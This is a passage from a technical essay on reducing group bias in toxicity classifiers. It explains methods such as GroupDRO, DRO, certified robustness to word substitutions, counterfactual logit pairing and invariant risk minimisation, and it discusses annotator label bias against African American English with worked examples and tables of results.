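So the engineer needs no group labels, only a lower limit on the size of the smallest group. If that limit is 10%, the radius is $(10-1)^2 = 81$. Putting all the weight on one tenth of the data requires a radius of only $0.1 \times 9^2 + 0.9 \times 1 = 9$, while a radius of 81 allows all the weight to fall on the worst 1.2% of examples. Training therefore covers mixes far more extreme than the minority group by itself.

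Searching over every possible reweighting would be hopeless, but the problem has an equivalent form, its dual, with a single extra number $\eta$:

$$R_{\mathrm{dro}}(\theta; r) = \min_{\eta}\left\{ C\left(\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[(\ell(\theta;Z)-\eta)_+^2\right]\right)^{1/2} + \eta \right\}$$

The constant $C$ grows with the radius, and $(x)_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. An example with a loss below $\eta$ contributes nothing, and squaring gives the largest losses more relative weight. With $\eta = 0.5$, examples with losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5 contribute 0, 0, 0.16 and 1. In practice the engineer can tune $\eta$ and train a neural network on the modified loss in the ordinary way.

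In the earlier example with plain distance, average-loss training returns exactly −1, while DRO returns a number close to 0. Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that if every group's loss stays low enough in each round, no group's share falls below the assumed minimum. They concede that this condition is hard to check in practice.

### A test with AAE and SAE tweets

The same researchers tested DRO on autocomplete, using the tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had sorted by inferred demographic group. They trained language models that predict each word from the one before it, on 366,361 tweets of which 10%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 90% were AAE. They trained one model with average loss and one with DRO on each mix, for a total of ten systems. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each retyped ten AAE tweets or ten SAE tweets with one system's suggestions. They rated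 their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using the system. Fifty workers tested each combination of system and dialect, for a total of 1,000 responses.

Median satisfaction in the minority group was 3.7 with average-loss training and 4.0 with DRO, and the share of workers who would keep using the system rose from 70% to 85%. Satisfaction and retention for SAE fell slightly. The workers' comments suggest this may be because people valued a system that could complete slang more than one that completed common words, which the researchers had not planned for.

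This evidence is encouraging but indirect. The workers copied AAE tweets, whether or not they spoke the dialect, and the changes over time came from a simulation that used their answers. Autocomplete is also easier than toxicity detection in one respect, because the right answer is the next word in the tweet and no rater has to judge what the writer meant.

### Naming the groups

The alternative is to say which groups matter. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed the best-known version, GroupDRO, for large neural networks. It requires a group label for every training example, but not when the classifier is in use. The groups are usually combinations of the correct label and some attribute that the model might use as a shortcut, such as "harmless and mentions Muslims". GroupDRO looks for the model whose highest group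 loss is as low as possible:

$$\min_\theta \max_g R_g(\theta)$$

Training keeps a weight $w_g$ for each group, and the weights start out equal. At each step the program measures the groups' losses, multiplies each weight by an exponential of the loss, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1:

$$w_g \leftarrow \frac{w_g\, e^{\eta_w R_g}}{\sum_h w_h\, e^{\eta_w R_h}}$$

The step size $\eta_w$ sets how fast the weights change. The program then updates the model as in ordinary training, except that each group's examples count in proportion to the group's weight.

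Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and the step size is 1. The new weights before rescaling are $0.5 \times e^{0.2} = 0.61$ and $0.5 \times e^{1.0} = 1.36$. Dividing by their sum, 1.97, gives about 0.31 and 0.69. If the losses stay the same, the next update gives 0.17 and 0.83. The weights stop changing once the model has improved enough on the second group that both losses are equal.

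Step sizes used in practice are much smaller. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists a default of 0.01, which would move the weights in this example only to 0.498 and 0.502. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which put all the weight on whichever group was worst at each step, was unstable. Their gradual version adds less than 5% to training time.

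### Why GroupDRO needs restraint

A large network can fit its training data almost perfectly. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so a model that minimises the average loss already minimises the highest group loss, and GroupDRO has almost no loss left to reduce.

Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated this on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are common in the contradictory pairs, so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever one appears. The smallest group, with 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, contains pairs where the second sentence has a negation word but follows from the first.

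The researchers trained BERT, a language model, for 20 passes over this data. With both average-loss training and GroupDRO, the model classified at least 99% of every group's training pairs correctly. On new pairs, its worst-group accuracy was 65.7% with average-loss training and 66.4% with GroupDRO. Memorising a small group's examples evidently did little to help the model classify new ones from that group.

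The remedy is regularisation, meaning any restraint that keeps a model from fitting the training data perfectly. The model then makes some training errors, and the objective determines which groups they affect. After only three passes through the training data, average-loss training reached 66.0% worst-group accuracy and 82.8% average accuracy, while GroupDRO reached 77.7% and 81.4%. A strong penalty on large weights worked well for two image datasets but did not help BERT.

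Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test performance. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a tuned constant, so a group of 100 gets an extra $C/10$ and a group of 10,000 gets $C/100$. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

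All this weakens the case for a guarantee. The inequality at the start of this section holds for any losses, but training can only use losses on the training data. How well the model performs on a small group's new text depends on regularisation and on how much of that group's text was in the training data.

### CivilComments

The usual text benchmark for testing this view is CivilComments, as prepared for *WILDS*. It contains 448,000 comments, each judged for toxicity by at least ten crowdworkers. Majority votes determined whether a comment was labeled toxic and which identities it mentioned. The eight identities and two labels make the 16 overlapping groups described earlier. Some of the eight combine finer labels. "LGBTQ" merges five, including one for transgender people, and "other religions" merges Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist mentions with the remaining faiths. Merging gave every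 group at least 500 test comments, but a classifier's failure on one of the merged identities might not show in the score.

In the original experiments, a small version of BERT trained to minimize average loss reached 92.2% average accuracy and 56.0% worst-group accuracy. The same model trained with GroupDRO reached 90.2% and 69.1%. GroupDRO thus raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points but lowered average accuracy by two points, which amounts to about 2,700 extra errors on the 133,782 test comments.

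However, this version of GroupDRO used no information about identities. Its two groups were toxic and harmless comments, and sampling those equally often did just as well. When the researchers also separated comments that mention Black people from the rest, GroupDRO's score rose to 70.0%, but that increase was well within the variation between runs. Using all 512 combinations of label and identities also made little difference. Most of the gain evidently came from giving more weight to toxic comments, which are a minority in the data. This fits the claim that average-loss training neglects rare examples, but it is weak support for the claim that naming the disadvantaged groups repairs the gap between them.

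Newer methods have raised the score by a few points. The table gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy, in percent. It includes results from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

| Results from | Average-loss training | GroupDRO | Highest worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WILDS* | 92.2 / 56.0 | 90.2 / 69.1 | 89.9 / 70.0 |
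| Park and colleagues | 85.4 / 63.7 | 81.8 / 70.6 | 81.7 / 74.0 |
| Jo and colleagues | 92.1 / 58.6 | 89.9 / 69.0 | 90.9 / 72.9 |

The 74.0% comes from a method that Park and colleagues built on GroupDRO. It also penalises the classifier for relying on directions in its internal representation that separate identities within the same label. A method that blends pairs of training examples reached 73.7%, and the gap between the two is smaller than the variation in the 74.0% between runs, which was about a point. Six years after the benchmark appeared, the best methods still misclassify more than a quarter of the comments in their worst group.

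The rows of the table are not directly comparable. Park and colleagues took their figures for average-loss training and GroupDRO from an earlier comparison, and they list 148,304 training comments where *WILDS* has 269,038. The lower average accuracy of 85.4% suggests that the test comments differ too. Park and colleagues also describe a coarser version of the benchmark with four groups, defined by the label and by whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities. That version pools comments about Muslims with comments about Christians and men, so the average can hide a bad result for one identity. A classifier that scores 75% on four groups may therefore be worse than one that scores 70% on sixteen. Before comparing two papers, a reader has to check which groups each used for scoring and which it used for training.

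### Doing without group labels in training

Several methods aim for the benefit of GroupDRO without labelling the training data by group. Just Train Twice trains a model normally, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on them. CVaR, short for conditional value at risk, minimises the average loss on the worst fraction of examples, say the worst tenth. That average is at least as high as the loss of any group that makes up a tenth of the data or more, so it gives the same kind of bound as the chi-square ball. On CivilComments, Jo and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 69.3% for Just Train Twice, about the same as GroupDRO. But both methods fall well short of GroupDRO on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognise blond hair. Park and colleagues list 62.6% for average-loss training, 64.1% for CVaR, 70.0% for Just Train Twice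 and 89.0% for GroupDRO. These methods also rarely avoid group labels entirely, because researchers usually choose their settings by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set.

### When the worst-off examples are the wrong ones

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the examples with the highest losses may not come from a disadvantaged group. A majority group can have a low average loss and still produce a long tail of hard cases, such as sarcasm, and DRO may then give those cases the most weight. In classification, the least favourable reweighting may put all the weight on misclassified examples, regardless of who wrote them. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore call the method unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as loans and admissions, where people already know which groups have suffered from bias.

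GroupDRO is the obvious reply, since it directs training toward groups that someone has chosen. Those groups need not be chosen perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues repeated their CelebA experiment without labels for which photographs showed men, the attribute behind the shortcut. They instead gave the program labels for a related attribute, wearing lipstick, and four irrelevant ones, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy on the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right attribute and 37.8% for average-loss training.

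But someone has to think of an attribute that is at least close to the relevant one. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* that clean divisions into groups are rare outside benchmarks, and that these methods weaken when the test data contain a group missing from the training data. CivilComments, for example, has no dialect labels, so training a model for its worst identity group doesn't specifically train it to treat AAE fairly.

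High loss can also mean that a group's comments are harder to judge. If raters often disagreed about comments that mention a certain religion, no model could match their labels closely, and GroupDRO would keep raising that group's weight while the other groups got worse. *WILDS* suggests comparing each group's loss with the lowest loss a model could achieve on it. The researchers could not estimate that minimum for CivilComments because some groups are too small to train a good model on alone. Comments that mention Black people, for instance, make up less than 4% of the training data.

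Hashimoto and colleagues also name noise as a limit. A mislabelled example has a high loss whenever the model predicts its true label, so a cluster of such examples can't be told apart by loss from a poorly served minority. With a radius that lets all the weight fall on 1.2% of the data, a small share of wrong labels could dominate training.

Jo and colleagues measured the damage on images by randomly flipping training labels. On Waterbirds, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with the original labels. It fell to 72.9% with 10% of the labels flipped and to 52.2% with 30% flipped, even though GroupDRO had group information. Their own method, POTER, sets weights by comparing each training example with a small reference set, not by using losses. It gives more weight to examples that resemble the underrepresented groups in that set. With 30% of the labels flipped, POTER still reached 85.3%.

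This is a good reply to random noise, but the flipped-label results are for photographs. On CivilComments, without added noise, POTER's 71.0% is only two points above GroupDRO. POTER also relies on a reference set with trustworthy labels. In CivilComments, the validation and training labels come from the same crowdsourcing process, so a prejudice that most raters share would appear in both.

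## The view that making classifiers indifferent to wording repairs the gap

GroupDRO only indirectly corrects harmful shortcuts, such as treating "gay" as a sign of abuse. A more direct approach is to choose words that should not affect the classifier's answer, then train it to give the same answer whichever of them a comment contains.

The methods for doing this come from research on adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly to fool a classifier. A spammer might replace words with synonyms until a filter lets the message through. A classifier $f$ that labels a text $x$ correctly withstands every such attack on it if

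$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for all } x' \in S(x)$$

where $S(x)$ contains every version of the text that synonyms can produce. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, define fairness between identities in nearly the same way. If $\Phi(x)$ contains the versions of a comment that name a different identity, and $f$ now stands for the toxicity score, they require

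$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } x' \in \Phi(x)$$

for some small tolerance $\epsilon$. The two conditions differ mainly in which changes they cover. If "he" and "she" count as interchangeable, a classifier that withstands word substitution must also treat "He is a good singer" and "She is a good singer" alike.

Treating two versions of a comment the same when they differ only in identity terms does not guarantee equal error rates across groups. Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier can meet this standard and completely fail equalised odds, or the reverse. Suppose comments about Muslims are mostly about politics and comments about lesbians are mostly about family life. A classifier that ignores identity terms but mistakes political arguments for toxic comments will still flag harmless comments about Muslims more often than harmless comments about lesbians.

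### Guarantees against synonyms

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed up to eight similar words as substitutes for each word in a text. The median film review in their data then had $10^{31}$ versions, too many to check one by one. They instead used interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates a range that must contain the classifier's output for every version.

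A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers. For every position in the list, the program finds the lowest and highest value among the word and its substitutes. It then carries these ranges through the network's arithmetic, layer by layer. Suppose one word contributes $a$, between 0.1 and 0.3, another contributes $b$, between 0.2 and 0.4, and the network computes $2a - b$. The result can't be lower than $0.2 - 0.4 = -0.2$ or higher than $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$. If the classifier flags results above 0.5, no choice of substitutes can get this text flagged.

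The range can be too wide, because the extreme values at different positions may belong to different words. Training therefore minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss and the highest loss in the range, which also narrows the network's ranges. On film reviews, an ordinary network was right 89% of the time, but 8% of the time when a program chose word substitutions to cause errors. With IBP, these figures were 81% and 75%. A network trained instead with randomly altered reviews added to its data was right only 35% of the time under attack.

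IBP suits small networks. The ranges widen with every layer, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that for BERT they become too wide to be useful. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids the problem with randomised smoothing, which needs only the classifier's answers. The method makes many copies of a text, replaces each word in each copy with a random choice from a pool of up to 100 similar words, classifies all the copies, and takes the most common answer.

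The guarantee comes from the overlap between pools. Replacing a word with a synonym changes its pool only partly, so most of the random copies could have come from either version of the text. If $q_i$ is the smallest overlap between the pool of word $i$ and the pool of any of its synonyms, then no combination of substitutions can change an answer's share of the vote by more than

$$1 - q_1 q_2 \cdots q_L$$

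where $L$ is the number of words. A word without synonyms has an overlap of 1 and makes no difference. Suppose only two words have synonyms, with overlaps of 0.95 and 0.9. Vote shares can then move by at most $1 - 0.855 = 0.145$. The winning answer could lose that much while its rival gains as much, so its lead has to exceed 0.29. In a choice between "toxic" and "harmless", it needs more than 64.5% of the votes.

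SAFER could guarantee BERT's correct answer for 87% of film reviews, whereas an attack on ordinary BERT cut its accuracy from 91% to 20%. Larger word pools distort the text more, and a smaller network's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 88% with a pool of 100 words to 68% with a pool of 1,000.

### Does the guarantee help groups?

In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested the argument directly. They trained a small convolutional network (CNN) with IBP, and BERT with SAFER, on two tasks. The first was detecting toxicity in 1.8 million comments released by Jigsaw, with groups defined by mentions of gender and sexual orientation. The second was inferring people's occupations from their online biographies, with groups defined by binary gender.

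For toxicity, they added up the absolute differences between each group's false positive and true positive rates and the overall rates, as Dixon and colleagues had done. A total of zero would mean equalised odds. Some runs also treated pairs such as "he" and "she" as synonyms.

| Toxicity classifier | AUC | False positive gap | True positive gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, ordinary training | 0.957 | 0.197 | 0.311 | 0.508 |
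| CNN, IBP | 0.913 | 0.005 | 0.179 | 0.184 |
| CNN, IBP with gender swaps | 0.947 | 0.062 | 0.175 | 0.237 |
| BERT, ordinary training | 0.914 | 0.290 | 0.263 | 0.553 |
| BERT, SAFER | 0.918 | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.286 |
| BERT, SAFER with gender swaps | 0.968 | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.347 |

IBP reduced the total gap by almost two-thirds, and SAFER reduced it by almost half. Three methods designed to reduce bias barely changed it, with totals between 0.491 and 0.525. However, IBP also made the CNN somewhat worse at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones. A classifier can have a small gap and still perform poorly, since one that catches no toxic comments for any group has no true positive gap.

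The gain was much smaller for occupations. IBP reduced the true positive gap from 0.131 to 0.127, and SAFER reduced it from 0.148 to 0.134. Pruksachatkun and colleagues write that IBP beat the other bias-reduction methods on both tasks, but their own figures for occupations contradict this. The other three methods reached gaps of 0.106, 0.114 and 0.118, all smaller than the gap with plain IBP.

It is also unclear why the toxicity gap fell. The synonym lists let "girl" become "girls" or "women", but not "boy", and they contain no explicit swaps between sexual orientations. So the guarantee did not cover the changes that matter most to the argument. The researchers suggest that robust training makes a network rely less on any single word. As evidence, they used a tool that estimates which words influenced a decision, and applied it to 488 comments that the ordinary CNN had wrongly flagged and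 the robust one had not. Gender terms appeared 37 times among the ordinary CNN's five most influential words per comment, and 23 times among the robust CNN's. But some drop was to be expected in comments selected this way.

If indifference to identity was the cause, adding the gender swaps should have helped. It did help with occupations, where the gap fell from 0.127 to 0.104 with IBP and from 0.134 to 0.097 with SAFER. For toxicity, both totals rose, though they stayed well below those of ordinary training. Pruksachatkun and colleagues think this may be because the swaps covered only male and female terms, while the test also covered other genders and sexual orientations. That would explain why the totals didn't fall better than it explains why they rose. The swaps also raised the AUC of both networks, so the versions without swaps, which had the smallest gaps, were worse at recognising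 toxicity.

The BERT results raise a further doubt, because the gain in robustness to synonyms was so small that it is unlikely to have halved the gap by itself. On the researchers' measure, BERT scored 0.950 on the toxicity data before SAFER and 0.967 after it. SAFER also trains the network on randomly altered text, which may have helped in some other way. Both networks are now several generations old, and the study is best read as an early sign that the goals of robustness and fairness can coincide.

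### Pairing comments that differ in identity

Garg and colleagues had already tried a method that covers identity terms explicitly. An ordinary toxicity classifier of theirs gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. Their method, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a penalty to the training loss whenever such a swap changes the output:

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,|g(x) - g(x')|$$

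Here $J$ is the ordinary loss, $y$ is the correct label, and $g(x)$ is the logit, the network's raw output before it becomes a score between 0 and 1. The program picks $x'$ at random from the swapped versions of the comment. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes differences more heavily. The method encourages equal outputs but, unlike IBP and SAFER, does not guarantee them.

The researchers trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, applied the penalty to 35 identity terms, and held out other terms for testing. They compared the penalty with masking, which replaces each of those 35 terms with the same placeholder, and with augmentation, which adds copies of comments with the identity terms swapped to the training data. The first two columns of figures show the average change in score when an identity term changes in a short harmless comment. The last two show the average difference between identities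 in false positive and false negative rates.

| Method | Change in score, trained terms | Change in score, new terms | FPR gap | FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Masking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
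| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

With strong pairing ($\lambda = 1$), swapping trained terms had almost no effect, and the gap in false positives halved. AUC on ordinary comments hardly changed. But terms outside the list benefited little, and the gap in missed toxic comments grew from 0.082 to 0.104, so groups were less equally protected. The weakest penalty narrowed both gaps slightly.

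A classifier can give harmless sentences about two groups the same score and still wrongly flag both. With masking, "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" both scored 0.61, so a site with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged them. With strong pairing, both scored 0.14.

### When a swap changes the meaning

One objection is that identity terms are sometimes relevant to toxicity. "That's so gay" is a common insult, unlike "That's so straight." Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric and accept that forcing equal scores on them can harm the more vulnerable group. They examined 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier caught and the one trained with strong pairing missed. One of the researchers judged 27 of them to be asymmetric. That accounts for about a third of the misses, and the other 56 need a different explanation. The ordinary classifier may have caught some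 of those partly because it treated identity terms as signs of toxicity.

Their first remedy was to apply the penalty only to harmless comments, where asymmetry should be rarer. This did not work as intended, because the network learned to represent the trained identity terms almost identically. Swapping those terms then had little effect on the scores of toxic comments too, with the average change falling from 0.241 to 0.029.

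Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021) offer a better reply in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*. A post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries remains hateful if "Hispanics" replaces "Mexicans", but not if "women" does. Their program therefore uses the language model GPT-2 to estimate how likely each version of a sentence is, and pairs the original only with versions that are at least as likely. On posts from the social network Gab, this kept the classifier's F1 score, which balances missed hate against false alarms, at 73.3. Applying Garg and colleagues' method to all swaps of harmless posts lowered it to 70.0. The spread of false positive rates between identity terms, measured on harmless newspaper sentences, fell from 6.6 to 2.4 points with the new method and rose to 7.7 with Garg and colleagues' method.

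The spread of true positive rates changed little, falling from 38.3 to 37.5 points on Gab and rising from 40.8 to 42.8 on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. So even better-chosen pairs did little to equalise protection. The choice of pairs is also unreliable. When the researchers themselves acted as annotators and picked the better of two swaps, they agreed with the program 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

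Human raters can make this judgement instead. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) asks them whether a classifier would cause harm by treating two texts differently. By that standard, "I hate white people" and "I hate straight people" should receive the same label. Language models have since made the swaps more natural. *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble* (2024) prompts a model to rewrite a sentence while keeping its intent, so that a threat against "that boy" becomes one against "that girl" and the pronouns change to match.

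Better swaps have not removed the trade-off. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025), every model trained on swapped examples became more consistent across identities on harmless text but less consistent on toxic text.

Current classifiers still fail the swap test, mainly by missing hateful statements. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four language models 421 HateCheck templates, each filled in with seven groups. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and for DeepSeek Flash the gap was 4.4 points. Hy4 did not flag "I really can't stand women like you" but flagged the same sentence about trans people. Differences in false positives mostly disappeared once the wording was the same for every group.

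This supports the original argument in one respect, because all seven versions of those hateful sentences should get the same label, and they would if the classifier's output didn't depend on which group was named. But the penalty that Garg and colleagues proposed applies only to harmless comments, so it would not directly target these errors.

*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes a more selective form of masking, which detects identity information in a prompt, determines whether it is relevant, and hides it from the language model if it isn't. This reduced differences in performance across 18 identities by 57% to 89% on four benchmarks. However, those benchmarks test the model's answers, not toxicity detection, where the identity is often part of what makes a comment hateful.

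### Learning what stays the same

All of these methods need a list of words or pairs. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to discover which features are unreliable by comparing several sets of training data, called environments. Mentions of race may predict toxicity strongly on a white supremacist forum and weakly elsewhere. IRM looks for features that predict the label equally well in both places. In its practical form, it minimises

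$$\sum_e \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_w R_e(w\Phi) \right\|^2_{w=1} \right]$$

where $R_e$ is the loss in environment $e$, $\Phi$ is the model's output, and $w$ is a number that multiplies it. The second term is zero if no environment would benefit from a slightly larger or smaller multiplier of its own. It grows when a feature deserves more trust in one environment than in another.

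Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, tried this on Civil Comments. They selected comments so that 80% of those mentioning a given identity were toxic in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test data. A classifier that relied on mentions of the identity to predict toxicity would therefore do very badly on the test.

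For comments about Black people, accuracy on the test data was 48.2% with average-loss training and 58.1% with IRM. The average of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates fell from 49.6 to 29.8 points. Results improved similarly for Muslim and LGBTQ identities, but accuracy did not improve for comments about mental illness or learning disabilities. Half of the test comments were toxic, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers estimated that a fully invariant model could reach 80%. They chose the models' settings partly by accuracy on the test data, which real users of the method could not do.

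The feature IRM found was probably comment length. When the researchers represented each comment by the sum of its word vectors, which tends to be larger for longer comments, IRM reached 62.3%. When they used the average, which removes most information about length, IRM fell to 50%. Length may be a fairer guide than identity, but it doesn't make a comment toxic, even if it is stable across the available environments. It would also be less useful on a platform that limits how long posts can be.

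### Distance from the decision boundary

Robustness can itself be unequal. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, define robustness bias as a difference in how far groups lie from the decision boundary, the line at which a classifier changes its answer. If $d(x)$ is an example's distance from that boundary, the bias against or in favour of group $P$ at distance $\tau$ is

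$$\left| \Pr(d(x) > \tau \mid x \in P) - \Pr(d(x) > \tau \mid x \notin P) \right|$$

counting only examples that the classifier gets right. In their illustration, a classifier labels every point correctly, but an attacker with a fixed budget can change the answer for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. A different boundary is just as accurate and leaves 30% of each group exposed.

For a toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.8, this would mean that harmless comments from one group score around 0.2 and those from another around 0.7. Neither group would have any false positives, so error rates would not reveal the difference, but one mild swear word could be enough to get the second group's comments flagged.

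Nanda and colleagues tested only images. When they trained networks to guess people's ages from photographs, faces labelled Black tended to lie closer to the boundary in every network. Adding a penalty for unequal distances reduced the bias. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), who also worked with images, found in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* that making a model fairer can make it easier to attack, and they identify the groups' distances from the boundary as a key reason. Chai and Wang (2023) prove in *To be Robust and to be Fair* that protecting a model's accuracy against attacks also helps protect its fairness against them, and vice versa. Their result concerns attacks that make a model less fair, and does not show that an unfair model becomes fair once it resists attacks.

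### Dialect is not a list of synonyms

These methods fit dialect poorly, whatever they do for identity terms. As Jia and Ye and their colleagues built them, IBP and SAFER replace words one for one, so the number of words stays the same. But AAE can drop "is" or, as in "iont", run two words into one. A guarantee that covers every synonym of every word in an SAE sentence therefore does not cover the same sentence in AAE.

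Longer synonym lists would not solve this. Of the 50,000 words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary, 24,389 had no substitutes. When they treated chains of similar words as equivalent, 19,122 words ended up in one class, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Jia and colleagues leave insertions and deletions to future work. Pruksachatkun and colleagues acknowledge that word swaps can produce nonsense, and that some cultural terms, such as "Christmas tree" and "Diwali lights", have no simple counterparts.

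Making classifiers robust to noise would not close the gap either. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared dialect texts with standard German texts in which a program had altered each word with 50% probability. For every trait tested except "friendly", all the models showed more bias against the dialect than against the noisy text.

Counterfactual logit pairing is more adaptable, because its penalty can compare any two texts that should get the same score. An engineer could in principle use AAE tweets and their SAE translations as pairs. The network would then learn from whole sentences instead of single words, but how well this worked would depend on how well the translations preserved the speaker's meaning.

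## The view that the fault lies in labels and data

GroupDRO and the word-substitution methods learn from human labels and mostly assume those labels are correct. If the people who labeled the data judged one group's writing more harshly, a model that fits the labels well will reproduce that bias, and fitting them more evenly across groups won't correct it.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts in AAE, 900 are harmless and 100 are toxic. Annotators label all the toxic posts as toxic, but also 180 of the harmless ones. A model that matches every label has a measured accuracy of 100% and a measured false positive rate of zero, because the tester uses the same labels. In fact it wrongly flags 180 of the 900 harmless posts, or 20%. A model that judged all 1,000 posts correctly would disagree with 180 labels, so its measured accuracy would be only 82%, and it would seem to miss 180 of the 280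 posts labeled toxic.

The biased model therefore gets the higher worst-group accuracy. When groups are split by label, as in *WILDS*, the correct model scores only 36% on AAE posts labelled toxic, and GroupDRO would keep adding weight to those posts until the model reproduced the annotators' labels. Average-loss training could even do less harm than GroupDRO, because it puts less weight on fitting annotators' mistakes about a small group.

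Not every wrong label leads to a wrong flag, though. Let $y$ be 1 if a post really is toxic and $\tilde y$ be 1 if its label says so. Let $a$ be the share of a group's harmless posts that annotators mark toxic, and $b$ the share of its toxic posts that they mark harmless. If the mistakes are otherwise random, the best score a model can learn from the labels for a post $x$ is

$$P(\tilde y = 1 \mid x) = a + (1 - a - b)\,P(y = 1 \mid x)$$

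With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0$, a plainly harmless post scores 0.2, which is below most thresholds. A borderline post with a 40% chance of being toxic scores 0.52 and crosses a threshold of 0.5. The mistakes do more damage when they follow a pattern. If all 180 mistakes were in posts containing a few dialect words, the model would learn to flag those words.

### AAE in two Twitter datasets

The best-known evidence for such a pattern comes from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), which examined two datasets that many hate speech researchers use. Thomas Davidson and colleagues released the first in 2017. Crowdworkers sorted its 24,783 tweets into hate speech (1,430), offensive (19,190) and neither (4,163). Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues released the second in 2018. Its 99,996 tweets are labelled hateful (4,965), abusive (27,150), spam (14,030)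 or none of these (the rest).

Neither dataset records dialect, so the researchers used Blodgett and colleagues' model to estimate the probability that each tweet was in AAE, based on its words. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the Davidson dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the Founta dataset. To see whether a single word was responsible, they recomputed the correlations repeatedly, each time leaving out the tweets that contained a particular word. The correlations barely changed, except that the one with "hateful" in the Founta dataset fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without tweets containing the form of the n-word that ends in "-a" or its plural.

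They then trained a neural network on each dataset and compared its errors on held-out tweets. The last two columns give the share of tweets without a given label to which the network still assigned that label.

| Training data | Tweets | Accuracy | Wrongly called offensive or abusive | Wrongly called "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson dataset | AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% | 1.1% |
| Davidson dataset | White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% | 7.9% |
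| Founta dataset | AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% | 4.2% |
| Founta dataset | White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% | 30.5% |

On the Davidson dataset, the network was more accurate on AAE than on white-aligned tweets, so a reader comparing group accuracies would have concluded that it served AAE better. The two AAE figures are consistent only if annotators had marked at least 88% of the AAE test tweets as offensive. The network usually labeled those tweets offensive too, but it did badly on the few that annotators had not marked as offensive.

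The 46.3%, often quoted as proof of label bias, measures errors that the network added to those in its labels. It covers only tweets that the annotators had not marked as offensive, so a network that only copied its labels would have scored zero. The added errors probably arose because the network treated dialect words as a shortcut. In the example of 1,000 posts, if a model copies the 180 wrong labels and also flags 90 of the 720 posts that annotators marked harmless, its measured false positive rate is 12.5% and its real one is 30%. A robustness method might remove the 90 added errors, but it cannot identify the 180 wrong labels.

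The same gap appeared outside the labelled datasets. On 56 million tweets sorted by inferred dialect, the network trained on the Davidson dataset rated AAE tweets 38.7% likely to be offensive on average, against 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. The researchers also tested tweets by 374 African American and 3,184 white people who had stated their race in a survey. The averages for these tweets were 20.0% and 13.5%, a ratio of about 1.5. The network trained on the Founta dataset gave similar ratios on both collections.

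### Five datasets and an objection

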